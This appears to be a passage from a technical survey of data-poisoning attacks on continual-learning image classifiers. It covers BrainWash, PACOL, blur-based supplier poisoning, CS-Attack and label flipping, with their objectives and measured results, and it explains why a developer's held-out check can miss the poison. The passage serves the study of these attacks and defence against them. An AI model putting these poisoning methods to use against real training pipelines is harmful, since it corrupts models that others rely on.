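Insiders can copy a model's parameters, and so can an outside firm that the maker hires to train it. If the maker publishes the model, anyone can copy them. Liu and Ditzler point out that in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, each participant receives a copy.

An attacker's copy of a continual learner's parameters also goes out of date as the learner keeps training. BrainWash and the white-box version of PACOL both start from the parameters the learner has just before the poisoned task. An attacker who downloads a published model has those parameters only if the developer continues training from that same version.

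The architecture is easier to guess, since many developers use standard networks. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) relies on this. The attacker sees neither the victim's parameters nor the replayed pictures, but trains a surrogate classifier and generator that closely resemble the victim's. The attacker then gives some pictures wrong labels and a trigger that varies from picture to picture. The victim's generator learns the wrong labels but mostly fails to reproduce the triggers, so replay later teaches the classifier wrong labels for pictures without a trigger.

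In one test on Split MNIST, Kang and colleagues gave the surrogate classifier a different architecture from the victim's. They mislabelled 5% of each task's pictures and altered another 5% without changing their labels. Accuracy on past tasks fell from 90% to 35%. With the same amounts of poison, it stayed above 70% in their standard set-up, where the architectures were similar. Knowing less should not help an attacker, so the two runs may have differed in some other way or varied by chance. We can't tell from them how much knowing the architecture helps.

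Finally, the attacker may know the method the model uses to limit forgetting. BrainWash does not need this knowledge, because its attacker simulates ordinary training on the new task and ignores any penalty the maker adds. Li and Ditzler's attacker has the parameters but not the importance values that a regularization-based method assigns to them. Kang and colleagues' attack applies only to generative replay, and Kluss and Bunzel's perturbation attacks require knowledge of both the model and its learning method. An insider would know the method, and so might anyone who reads the maker's technical documentation.

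### How much data, and how many tasks

Papers measure the share of poisoned data against different totals. Liu and Ditzler count it within each poisoned task. In BrainWash, Abbasi and colleagues count it across all the tasks, so poisoning the whole of the last of five CIFAR-100 tasks counts as 20%. Pawlak and colleagues also count it across all the tasks, but split the data differently. So 5% means a twentieth of a task for Liu and Ditzler, a quarter of a task in the five-task BrainWash experiment, and half of a task for Pawlak and colleagues.

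The share of training data an attacker controls often determines how well the attack works. In Kang and colleagues' main test on Split MNIST, the attacker mislabelled 25% of each task's data and altered another 15%, and accuracy on past tasks fell to about 25%. When the attacker mislabelled 15% and altered 10%, accuracy fell to 30%. An attacker could supply that much bad data as the sole supplier, but not as one contributor among many.

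The number of poisoned tasks matters less consistently. Umer and colleagues repeated their backdoor attack with only the last two tasks poisoned, and then with only the last one. With the trigger on half of the first task's test pictures, accuracy on that task was 90.4% with two poisoned tasks and 91.4% with one, compared with 68.6% when they poisoned all four later tasks, so repeating the attack helped. On Split MNIST the figures were 76.1%, 76.0% and 75.1% in the same order, so one poisoned task did nearly as much harm as four. They suggest this is because the wrong label was always "0" in the first experiment but differed from task to task in the second, which weakened the link between the trigger and any one label.

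These attackers also differ in when they act. Most wait until the model has learned the old task and then poison a later one. Kang and colleagues' attacker poisons each task while the model is learning it, so that the model forgets that task once training moves on. An attacker who acts early also needs the poison to survive later training. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) designed two backdoors for that purpose in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*.

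### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Liu and Ditzler define three kinds of attacker by what each knows about the model. A white-box attacker has its parameters. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither.

Terms such as "black-box" leave out most of the assumptions above, and papers use them differently. Liu and Ditzler's black-box attacker has the new task's data and a sample of the old task's data. Umer and Polikar (2022, *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*) call their attack black-box because the attacker has training data but not the model's parameters, although the attacker must also add the trigger to test inputs. Kluss and Bunzel use the term for swapping labels or pictures between tasks, which can require pictures of a class that the model has not yet been trained on.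 Black-box access usually means that the attacker can see the model's answers, but none of these three attacks relies on seeing them.

Terms such as "black-box" don't rank attackers from strong to weak. The BrainWash attacker has the learner's parameters but no old-task data, while PACOL's black-box attacker has old-task data but not the parameters. Which attacker is more realistic depends on whether the parameters or the data are easier to get.

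| Attack | Old-task data | Model | Learning method | Share of each poisoned task altered | Tasks poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues, 2020 | None for training, but the attacker marks old-task inputs at test time | No access | Not needed | 1%, mislabelled | All four later tasks, the last two, or the last |
| Umer and Polikar, 2022 | As above | No access | Not needed | 1%, mislabelled | One |
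| Li and Ditzler, 2022 | Yes | Parameters | Importance values unknown | A limited fraction, labels kept | Several later tasks |
| Liu and Ditzler, 2023, white-box | Yes | Parameters | Importance values and replay generator unknown | 1–5%, labels kept | Last two of five |
| The same, grey-box | A separate sample | Architecture only | As above | As above | As above |
| The same, black-box | A separate sample | No access | As above | As above | As above |
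| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Sees each task as it arrives, but not the replayed data | Similar architecture in most tests, no parameters | Generative replay | 25% mislabelled and 15% altered in the main tests | Each task as it arrives |
| Abbasi and colleagues, 2023 | None | Parameters | Unknown | All of it in the main tests, labels kept | The last |
| Pawlak and colleagues, 2025 | None | No access | Unknown | All of it, or all pictures in half of its classes, labels kept | One |
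| Kluss and Bunzel, 2026, swaps | Labels or pictures from another task | No access | Not needed | All of it | One |
| The same, perturbations | At least a label from another task, and for some versions its pictures | Parameters | Known | The task's pictures, slightly changed | One |

Pawlak and colleagues published a similar comparison, which is slightly unfair to earlier work. It lists PACOL as needing access to the model, but only the white-box version does. It lists Umer and colleagues as poisoning several tasks, although they also tested poisoning just one. It errs in favor of Kang and colleagues, listing their attacker as having access to a single task when that attacker poisons every task in turn.

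In 2022, Umer and Polikar attacked class-incremental learners using one task's data and no access to the model. Pawlak and colleagues describe their own attack as the first to do this, but the comparison omits Umer and Polikar's. The earlier attack also required the attacker to mark inputs at test time. Pawlak and colleagues' attack requires neither that nor wrong labels, so it still requires the least knowledge of any attack in the table.

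### One supplier and some blur

Pawlak and colleagues imagine a model maker who buys training data from several providers, one of them malicious. The malicious provider sees only its own data and does not know when the maker will use it. In continual learning, that data may make up an entire task, whereas in ordinary training one provider among many could corrupt only a small part of the total.

Without a model, the attacker cannot compute perturbations and instead uses standard image corruptions such as blur, noise and heavy compression. These come from a public collection used to test how well classifiers perform on poor images. The main results use blur. The attacker blurs every picture in the task in the uniform version, and only the pictures in half of the task's classes in the bait version.

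Suppose the bedroom task has only two classes, pillows and lamps, and the attacker blurs the pillow pictures as bait. The robot can classify every training picture correctly by calling anything blurred a pillow and anything sharp a lamp, without learning much about either object. Kettles in the kitchen are sharp too, so the robot may start to call them lamps. Pawlak and colleagues found this kind of error after a bait attack on two CIFAR-10 classes. By the end of training, the model almost never predicted the blurred class and predicted the untouched class far too often, at the expense of the other classes.

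The table compares LwF's results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pawlak and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into one task of 50 classes followed by five tasks of ten, and poisoned the fourth. The figures show percentage accuracy on clean test images at the end of each sequence, averaged over five runs.

| Data and attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
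| CIFAR-10, uniform | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10, bait | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | about 17 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100, bait | about 24 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 39.9 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the totals, which weight every task equally. On CIFAR-100, the uniform attack lowered total accuracy from 48.8% to 39.1%, and roughly two thirds of that loss came from the earlier tasks. On CIFAR-10, the uniform attack did far less damage than the bait.

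Pawlak and colleagues conclude that the bait version is stronger even though it alters half as many pictures. This is clearly true on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the uniform attack did slightly more damage overall, while the bait attack did more to later tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes, the uniform attack did more damage throughout. It lowered total accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7%, while the bait attack lowered it to 35.1%.

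The results also depend heavily on the learner. With EWC on CIFAR-100, total accuracy fell only from 33.9% to 32.9% under the uniform attack and to 31.8% under the bait. The "devastating" effects in the paper's title occur mainly with LwF and a closely related method.

The harm to other classes disappeared in joint training, because a robot trained on sharp kettles and sharp lamps together learns that not everything sharp is a lamp. But the poisoned classes were harmed more than in sequential training. The bait lowered accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 pair by 47.4 points in joint training, from 93.6% to 46.2%, and by only 8.3 points in sequential training.

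### Why the maker's own check passes

A careful maker would hold back some of the bedroom pictures from training and measure accuracy on them. Pawlak and colleagues tried this check with LwF on CIFAR-100. The held-back pictures came from the same poisoned task and had the same corruption, so accuracy on them looked reasonable under every version of the attack. Accuracy on clean pictures of the same classes was much lower. Without poison, the two accuracies were almost the same.

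The check works particularly badly against the bait because blurred pillows are as easy to recognize in the held-back pictures as in the training pictures, so the robot passes by using the blur. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean pictures of the poisoned pair just after training was 45.8%, compared with 67.2% in the clean run, but the maker has no clean pictures to reveal this. The maker also doesn't know what accuracy to expect on a task the robot has never learned before, so a mediocre score would not be a clear warning.

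Testing on clean bedroom pictures would reveal the problem in the bedroom but not the damage in the kitchen. To detect the kitchen damage, the maker would need to keep some kitchen pictures for testing. A maker who deletes pictures to save storage could probably keep a few hundred, but one who promised the family to delete them could not. A maker who is free to keep kitchen pictures could also train on them, which is a good defence against this attack.

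### Where the attack stops working

Pawlak and colleagues gave some learners a memory of 2,000 stored examples. On CIFAR-10, with ordinary training plus this memory, the bait attack left accuracy on earlier tasks at 73.8%, compared with 73.9% in the clean run, and accuracy on later tasks rose by half a point. Accuracy on the poisoned task still fell sharply, as it did in joint training. But because the attacker can poison only one task, every example stored before the attack is guaranteed to be clean. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic. They did not test an attacker who could poison two tasks, and who might then get bad examples into the memory as well.

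The attacker must also corrupt nearly all the pictures in the targeted classes. On CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of the pictures in half of the task's classes did much less harm than blurring all of them. When the attacker altered less than about 90% of the pictures in a class, even the strongest corruption barely affected the other tasks. A second, honest supplier who provided a fifth of the pictures in each class would therefore prevent most of the harm.

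The mildest corruption had almost no effect on other tasks and acted more like the small random changes engineers often add to training pictures. Stronger corruption did more damage, but it is also easier to see. Mixing several kinds of corruption also weakened the attack. Poisoning the first task did the most harm to later learning, but a model's developer usually has more control over the first task than over any other.

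These limits suggest that attackers can make up for less knowledge with more control over the data. PACOL alters at most 5% of a task and keeps the labels correct, but needs old-task data and either the model or a surrogate. The backdoor attacks need only 1% of a task and no model, but they use wrong labels and require the attacker to mark test inputs. Pawlak and colleagues' attacker needs no knowledge, but must supply almost all the pictures for several classes.

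### Whether strong attackers are worth studying

Pawlak and colleagues object that most earlier attacks are unrealistic because they give the attacker data from several tasks, access to the model, or both. Liu and Ditzler partly agree, writing that a model's parameters can be difficult to obtain and that poison made for one model may not work on another. The usual reply is that white-box access is the worst case for the defender, as Li and Ditzler put it. A learner that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less.

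This reply works for a mathematical proof that covers every possible attack, but an experiment tests only the attack that someone thought to run. BrainWash, for instance, approximates the maker's whole training run with a single step, so an attack with the same access and a more accurate approximation might do more harm. Its results show that an attacker with the parameters can do at least as much damage as BrainWash does, but not that a learner that survives BrainWash is safe from everyone who has its parameters.

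The worst-case argument also assumes that the attackers being compared are allowed to make the same changes. PACOL's white-box attacker altered 5% of the images in the last two CIFAR-10 tasks within a fixed perturbation budget, and accuracy on the first task fell from 78.3% to 75.6%. Pawlak and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about the model and cut accuracy on earlier CIFAR-10 tasks by 18.5 points. These figures aren't directly comparable, because PACOL's target used generative replay and Pawlak and colleagues' used LwF. Still, the damage done by an attacker who may only slightly alter 5% of the images is not an upper bound on the damage a less knowledgeable attacker can do by blurring half the task.

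The maker's practices determine how realistic strong access is. If the maker publishes each stage and continues training from it, a data supplier has everything that BrainWash requires. If the parameters never leave the maker's servers, an attacker must be an insider, break in, or build a surrogate. Testing one attack at several levels of access helps the maker decide whether secrecy is worth the trouble. Among the attacks in the table, only PACOL has been tested at all three levels. On rotated digits, with 5% of the data altered, hiding the parameters and architecture reduced PACOL's damage by roughly a third to a half. It made no clear difference on Split MNIST.

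## Making a learner forget all its earlier tasks

An attacker who has the robot's current parameters and the bedroom pictures can make it forget the kitchen and the living room without having pictures of either. Abbasi and colleagues demonstrated an equivalent attack, BrainWash, on image classifiers in a paper first released in 2023 and extended for a 2024 conference.

In their main tests, the learner has a shared backbone that turns each picture into features, and a separate output layer, or head, for each task that turns those features into a class. The setting is task-incremental, so the learner always uses the right head. Training on a new task adds a head and changes the backbone but leaves the old heads unchanged. The attacker therefore has to shift the backbone until its features no longer suit the old heads. Forgetting is usually mild in this setting, so the difficulty of the problem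 is unlikely to explain severe forgetting.

### Recovering old tasks from the parameters

To plan the attack, the attacker needs examples on which to measure forgetting. BrainWash makes them by model inversion, working backwards from a trained model to inputs that resemble its training data. The attacker picks a class from the output head for an earlier task, then adjusts an image's pixels, with the model's parameters fixed, until the model confidently assigns the image to that class. Evasion attacks follow the same kind of gradient to make a model misclassify a real image. The attacker can count a head's outputs to find how many classes its task had, and doesn't need to know what the classes represent.

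This is difficult because many inputs produce the same output, and most of them look nothing like the training data. In the two-weight model, for example, the weights after the old task are (1, 0), so the model correctly outputs 1 for (1, 0), but it also outputs 1 for (1, 5) and (1, −300). If the attacker also looks for the smallest input that produces 1, the only solution is (1, 0), the old training example.

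BrainWash narrows the choice in a similar way. It favours images with small pixel values and with neighbouring pixels that resemble each other, as they do in photographs. Many image networks also have batch-normalization layers, which rescale features during training and store a running mean and variance of those features. The attacker looks for images whose features match these statistics.

Abbasi and colleagues compared these substitutes with real old-task data, using EWC on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Forgetting, measured as BWT with the sign reversed, was 5.2 points after clean training. It rose to 28.2 when the attacker had the real old images and 28.8 with only recovered ones, a difference small enough to be chance. When the images were recovered without any of the extra constraints, forgetting was 23.6. Abbasi and colleagues call this marginally worse, but the attack added about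 a fifth less forgetting than it did with the constraints.

So deleting the kitchen pictures barely hinders this attacker. The comparison covers one method and one set of very small images, and recovering useful substitutes from a larger model could be harder.

### The objective, and the term that makes an attacker cautious

With the recovered examples in hand, the attacker can write down the poisoning objective from earlier in a form that needs no old data:

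$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{(\hat x,\hat y)\,\in\,\text{recovered}} J\big(\tilde\theta,\psi_{\text{old}}^{*},\hat x,\hat y\big)\;-\;\eta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new}} J\big(\tilde\theta,\tilde\psi_{\text{new}},x_i,y_i\big)$$

$$\text{where}\qquad (\tilde\theta,\tilde\psi_{\text{new}})=\arg\min_{\theta,\,\psi}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new}}J(\theta,\psi,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the backbone and $\psi$ a head. The second line describes training on the altered new-task pictures. The first sum is the loss on the recovered examples after this training, with each old head unchanged, and the second is the loss on clean new-task pictures. The attacker wants the first sum to be large and the second to be small.

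The "reckless" attacker sets $\eta$ to zero, so only forgetting counts. This choice fits a case where the maker releases the robot without checking it. The "cautious" attacker expects the maker to measure accuracy in the bedroom, where a sharp drop could raise suspicion, and sets $\eta$ above zero to keep that accuracy up.

To solve either version exactly, the attacker would have to trace each pixel's influence through every update in the maker's training. A single pass through a ten-class CIFAR-100 task takes more than 300 updates at the batch size Abbasi and colleagues use. Their attacker instead simulates one update from the learner's current parameters, measures the loss on the recovered examples, adjusts the perturbations to increase that loss, and repeats. Simulating more updates would be more accurate.

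### Why the attacker can ignore the penalty

The attacker's simulation leaves out the victim's penalty. Abbasi and colleagues justify this by showing experimentally that the attack still works, and the penalty formula also suggests why it does.

Each term in an EWC-style penalty is $I_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$. When training on the new task begins, every parameter still has its old value, so the penalty is zero and its slope is zero too. The victim's first update is therefore the same with or without it, and the first update is the only one the attacker simulates. Adding the penalty to the simulation would change nothing. (This holds for penalties of that form, which may not describe all five methods in the tests.)

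The penalty resists changes from the second update onwards, but only to parameters rated as important, and the poisoned pictures continue to produce harmful updates throughout training. A penalty strong enough to stop all harmful changes would also stop the robot from learning the bedroom. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the strength of EWC's penalty on CIFAR-100, the attack increased forgetting at every setting. Stronger penalties weakened the attack only marginally and considerably reduced the learner's overall accuracy.

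### What it did to elastic weight consolidation

The main experiments covered five regularization-based methods: EWC, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), Riemannian Walk (RWALK), and two newer ones, AFEC and ANCL. They used CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet (100 classes of slightly larger photographs), each split into ten tasks, and Tiny ImageNet, split into twenty. Each learner trained on clean data for every task but the last, with its penalty tuned for the best balance between old and new tasks. The attacker then altered every picture in the last task, within a budget of 0.1 or 0.3.

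As a control, Abbasi and colleagues also trained each learner on pictures with uniform random noise of the same maximum size as the attacker's. This shows how much forgetting, if any, comes from noise that wasn't designed to cause it.

For EWC on CIFAR-100, the results were as follows. Accuracy is for clean pictures of the new task.

| Last task's pictures | Budget | BWT | New-task accuracy (%) |
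|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | −5.2 | 68.3 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | −5.1 | 67.0 |
| Cautious attack | 0.1 | −9.5 | 58.8 |
| Reckless attack | 0.1 | −12.6 | 51.0 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | −12.2 | 57.5 |
| Cautious attack | 0.3 | −24.7 | 42.2 |
| Reckless attack | 0.3 | −29.1 | 25.5 |

Because the poison arrives only with the last task, we can subtract the clean BWT to find how much forgetting the attack added. At the larger budget, 0.3 per pixel, the reckless attack added 23.9 points of forgetting, and random noise alone added 7.0. These figures don't show whether anyone would see a change of that size.

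The cautious attack still lowered new-task accuracy by 26.1 points, from 68.3% to 42.2%, which is more than the 19.5 points of forgetting it added on an average old task. Its extra term kept new-task accuracy 16.7 points higher than the reckless attack did, but random noise would have lowered it by only 10.8 points. A maker whose nine earlier tasks had each scored around 68% would probably investigate a tenth that scored 42%. The smaller budget doesn't help much, because the cautious attack then lowered new-task accuracy by 9.5 points and added only 4.3 points of forgetting.

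The two goals probably conflict because the attacker has to use the same pictures for both. A perturbation big enough to steer the backbone also causes the new head to rely on patterns that clean bedroom pictures don't contain.

Kang and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by delaying the harm. Their poison damages old tasks through the pictures the victim's generator later replays. In one of their runs, accuracy on clean first-task pictures stayed near 100% while the model was learning that task. Simply flipping a quarter of the labels on Split MNIST, by contrast, pushed accuracy on the current task below 20% from the second task on. Unlike BrainWash, though, their attack requires mislabeled pictures, and it works only if the victim uses generative replay.

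### Other methods, and the random-noise control

The other four methods also forgot more under attack, but the pattern is less regular than in EWC's results. This table gives BWT on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 0.3.

| Method | Clean | Random noise | Cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 | −12.2 | −24.7 | −29.1 |
| AFEC | −2.9 | −14.4 | −24.2 | −24.6 |
| ANCL | −0.1 | −3.6 | −6.2 | −30.4 |
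| MAS | −1.8 | −9.6 | −22.8 | −17.9 |
| RWALK | −6.0 | −25.5 | −32.5 | −21.6 |

Random noise made RWALK forget more than the reckless attack did. Based on their miniImageNet results, Abbasi and colleagues call ANCL and RWALK the most resistant methods, but on CIFAR-100 the reckless attack hurt ANCL more than it hurt any other method.

The cautious attacks on MAS and RWALK also gave odd results. An attacker who cares only about forgetting should cause at least as much of it as one who also has another goal. But at this budget, the cautious attack caused more forgetting in six of the 15 combinations of method and data set. Either the one-step approximation often misses the best perturbation, or results vary by several points from run to run. The published figures include no measure of spread, so we can't tell which, and small differences between methods are weak evidence.

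The smaller budget gives better evidence that the design of the perturbation matters. At a budget of 0.1, random noise changed BWT by less than three points in all 15 combinations, while the reckless attack added between 3.5 and 23.6 points of forgetting, with the largest effect on MAS with miniImageNet. At 0.3, both the attack and random noise do more damage.

Poisoning methods that ignore old tasks also cause a lot of forgetting. Abbasi and colleagues tried three on EWC with CIFAR-100. Unlearnable Examples, which adds noise meant to stop a model from learning anything useful from the pictures, lowered new-task accuracy to 3.7%, worse than guessing among ten classes, and BWT to −21.4. DeepConfuse gave a BWT of −19.4 and MetaPoison −22.9. The reckless version of BrainWash, which targets the old tasks, gave −29.1, roughly six to ten points lower. Badly disrupted training on a new task seems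 to damage the old ones even when the attack doesn't target them, which fits the finding by Peng and colleagues that ordinary updates already tend toward harmful directions.

The cautious version compares well here. It caused slightly more forgetting than MetaPoison and left new-task accuracy about seven points higher.

### How much data, which stage and which network

Abbasi and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into five tasks and poisoned varying shares of the last one. Forgetting grew with the share poisoned and with the budget, and they report that poisoning a small share was enough to cause it. In the experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, blur had little effect unless it covered nearly every picture in a class. An attacker who has the learner's parameters may need to control fewer pictures, although the two experiments used different learners and settings.

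To test whether the attack's effect depends on how many tasks the learner has already learned, they split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each and poisoned the 10th, 15th or 20th.

| Poisoned task | Forgetting, clean | Forgetting, attacked | Added per old task | Added, summed over old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.4 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 145 |
| 15th | 2.2 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 174 |
| 20th | 2.2 | 14.0 | 11.9 | 226 |

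One poisoned task does less damage to each old task in a more experienced learner, but more damage in total. The average falls, and Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the attack weakens as the poisoned task becomes a smaller part of everything the learner has seen. But by the 20th task there are 19 old tasks to damage instead of nine, and the last column, which multiplies the average by the number of old tasks, rises by more than half.

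The amount of forgetting the attack adds also depends on the network. With ANCL on CIFAR-100, the attack added 30.3 points of forgetting with the usual ResNet-18 and 10.6 with RegNetX, another standard design. New-task accuracy under attack was almost the same for both, at 44.3% and 43.3%. RegNetX started from a lower clean accuracy (66.8%, against 81.5%) and already forgot about seven points without an attack.

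### Learners that keep old examples

The 2024 version of the paper added two replay methods, experience replay (ER) and ER-ACE, each with a memory of 1,000 stored pictures. These tests were class-incremental, with one head for all 100 classes. The reckless attacker either recovered old pictures from the model, as before, or had read-only access to the victim's memory.

| Learner | Measure | Clean | Attack with recovered pictures | Attack with the stored pictures |
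|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | BWT | −18.9 | −23.1 | −27.7 |
| ER | New-task accuracy (%) | 71.2 | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| ER-ACE | BWT | −9.8 | −16.6 | −17.0 |
| ER-ACE | New-task accuracy (%) | 80.1 | 55.1 | 55.9 |

Abbasi and colleagues say the attack remains effective against replay, and it did increase forgetting in every case, but only by 4 to 9 points, compared with 24 for EWC. New-task accuracy fell by 17 to 25 points, so the attack harmed the poisoned task more than the average old task, as it had with EWC. The settings differ, so the comparison with EWC is rough, but a smaller increase in forgetting makes sense. Every stored kitchen picture pulls the robot back towards its old answers during training, and the attacker's simulation leaves that out. Unlike an EWC-style penalty, replay can affect the first update.

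Access to the real stored pictures made a clear difference with ER but hardly any with ER-ACE. Abbasi and colleagues did not test attacks that write to the memory, which they describe as much easier.

Learners that store examples can also be vulnerable to weaker attackers. In *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, Perla and colleagues (2025) used surrogate models and a data set that did not overlap with the victim's, and found significant vulnerabilities in several such learners.

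### Segmentation, where old classes appear in new pictures

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, pictures for the new task contain none of the old classes. But in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, a street scene that a supplier provides to teach "bicycle" will often also show cars and people, which the model has already learned to label.

In continual semantic segmentation, the labels for new pictures mark only the new classes. Everything else is labeled as background, including objects from classes the model learned earlier, such as cars. A model trained on these labels as they are would learn that cars are background, a problem called background shift. *Beyond Background Shift* (2025) describes a method that reduces forgetting by correcting this shift.

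One common correction keeps a frozen copy of the model from the previous stage. As *AAKR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the old model labels the parts of each new picture that the supplied labels leave as background, and the new model trains on the two sets of labels combined. The new model also learns to match the old model's predictions on the same pictures. The learner therefore retains much of what it knows about an earlier class, such as cars, by training on pictures that someone supplied for a later one, such as bicycles.

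An attacker can exploit this by altering those pictures. *Attacks on Continual Semantic Segmentation by Perturbing Incremental Samples* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CS-Attack (for "class shift"), which perturbs the pictures for the new classes. It significantly degraded the performance of several popular methods on both old and new classes, across three standard collections of everyday and street scenes (Pascal VOC, ADE20k and Cityscapes). The attacker prepares the pictures offline and doesn't need to know which continual learning method the victim uses.

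The attack probably damages old classes through the old model's labels. If a perturbation makes the old model mistake a car for a bus, the new model trains on that wrong label. *AAKR*, which shares several authors with the attack paper, supports this by using perturbations to protect old classes instead. It found that the learner forgot more about classes that the old model rarely predicted for the new pictures. So it perturbed copies of those pictures until the old model predicted these classes, then trained the learner on both the copies and the clean originals.

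In one test on Pascal VOC, a model learned 15 classes and then five more, one at a time. The score for each class is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, as a percentage of the area that either one covers. The average score on the first 15 classes was 74.3 with these perturbations and 63.4 with PLOP, an existing method whose training losses *AAKR* reuses. This result makes it plausible that some other alterations to new pictures would make a learner forget more of its old classes.

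BrainWash and CS-Attack both make a model forget old tasks by altering only new pictures, and neither requires the attacker to know how the victim limits forgetting. BrainWash can affect the old tasks only through the shared backbone and must first recover stand-ins for them, whereas CS-Attack targets segmentation, where the pictures being altered may already contain the old classes. The term "clean label" is also less clear in segmentation, because an attacker can leave every supplied label unchanged and still corrupt the labels that the old model generates.

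Yu and colleagues also count damage to new classes as part of the attack's success, because it defeats both purposes of continual learning, while the cautious version of BrainWash treats that damage as a drawback. A developer who tests only what the model has just learned can more easily catch an attack that damages the new classes.

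## Making a learner forget one chosen task

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) justify attacking a single old task on the grounds that users might lose trust in a model that fails at all its earlier tasks. They offer no evidence about how users behave, but the assumption is plausible. An owner who would return a robot that failed in every room may keep using one that fails only in the kitchen, and blame the lighting.

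### Measuring selectivity

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a similar aim in ordinary classifiers, which train once on all their data. They measure target damage, the rise in error on the group the attacker chose, separately from collateral damage, the rise in error on everything else. For a continual learner, the chosen group is one old task. Write $D_j$ for the damage to task $j$, which is its final accuracy in the clean run minus its final accuracy in the poisoned run. With $T$ tasks and target task $t$, selectivity is the damage to the target minus the average damage to the rest:

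$$S=D_t-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j\ne t}D_j$$

In the earlier example, the poisoned robot finished 25 points below the clean one in the kitchen, 18 in the living room and 1 in the bedroom. If the kitchen was the target, selectivity was 15.5 points, which is the 25-point drop there minus the average drop of 9.5 in the other two rooms. If the attack had lowered the living room score by only 2 points, with the same drops in the kitchen and bedroom, selectivity would have been 23.5.

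The formula averages over the other tasks, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on another. It also helps to check the largest loss on any one of them.

Jagielski and colleagues used 126 poisoned examples to produce a 74% error rate on one group of CIFAR-10 pictures, while accuracy on the rest stayed about the same. They argue that collateral damage stays small only if the group is easy to separate from the rest of the data, so their attacker looks for such a group. An attacker on a continual learner has less choice, because the developer sets the task boundaries.

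### Label flipping

The simplest way to make the robot fail in the kitchen is to teach it wrong names for kitchen objects. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker takes old kitchen pictures, gives them wrong labels and slips them in among the bedroom pictures. Training lowers the loss on every example, including the mislabeled ones, and a model that learns to call kettles toasters does worse on the real kitchen task. The attacker needs old-task pictures and some control over the labels, but doesn't need access to the model.

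Liu and Ditzler tried this on learners with generative replay. Each learner trained on five tasks, and the attacker put flipped examples from the first task into the last two. On Rotation MNIST, where each task shows the digits at a different angle, flipped examples equal to 1% of the data lowered first-task accuracy from 93.3% to 49.6%. At 5%, it fell to 16.5%. On Split MNIST, 5% lowered first-task accuracy from 87.1% to 4.3%.

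Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so a model that scores 4.3% on the old task has learned wrong answers to it as well as forgetting the right ones.

The same 1% of flipped examples lowered EWC's score on Rotation MNIST by only 2.4 points, and Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable, even though its generator keeps supplying imitations of the old task. A plausible explanation is that a solver that learns wrong labels during the fourth task can pass them on when it labels the imitations for the fifth. The comparison is rough, however, because the EWC learner used a different type of network and scored only 63.2% on the first task without any attack.

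Conflicting labels can also arrive in the opposite order, as in the tensor exchange tested by Kluss and Bunzel, where the learner first sees pictures of a later class with the wrong label. Swapping a whole task's pictures this way on CIFAR-10 increased forgetting of the poisoned task in all three learners, by up to about 25%.

### Imitating a mislabelled example

Kitchen pictures are conspicuous in a folder of bedroom pictures. PACOL is an attempt to get the same effect from bedroom pictures that keep their correct labels. It relies on the fact that training examples change a model's parameters only through their gradients. If the new task's data include flipped examples, one training step is

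$$\theta_{\text{next}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,x_{\text{new}},y_{\text{new}})-\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,x_{\text{old}},y_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\eta$ is now the size of the step. The last term does the harm. The attacker therefore alters some new-task pictures until they contribute nearly the same term:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\,x_{\text{new}}+\delta,\,y_{\text{new}})\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\,x_{\text{old}},\,y_{\text{wrong}}),\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

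This is the matching condition. If its two sides were equal, the step would give the parameters the same values as label flipping would.

In the two-weight model, a correctly labelled example can have exactly the same gradient as a mislabelled one. The model starts at weights (1, 0), which fit the old example, whose input is (1, 0) and label is 1. If the attacker relabels that example 0, its gradient is (2, 0), and training lowers the first weight, which the old task depends on. The clean new example has input (0, 1) and label 1, and its gradient of (0, −2) doesn't change the first weight. But if the attacker changes the new input to about (−0.618, 0) and keeps the label 1, the gradient becomes (2, 0), the same as for the relabelled old example.

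The budget prevents this. If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.2, the best choice for matching the direction is (−0.2, 0.8). Its gradient is (0.48, −1.92), about 76 degrees away from the one the attacker wants. Most of the step goes into learning the new task, and only a small part damages the old one. A picture has far more coordinates to adjust, so an attacker can probably get closer to the desired direction, but not match it exactly.

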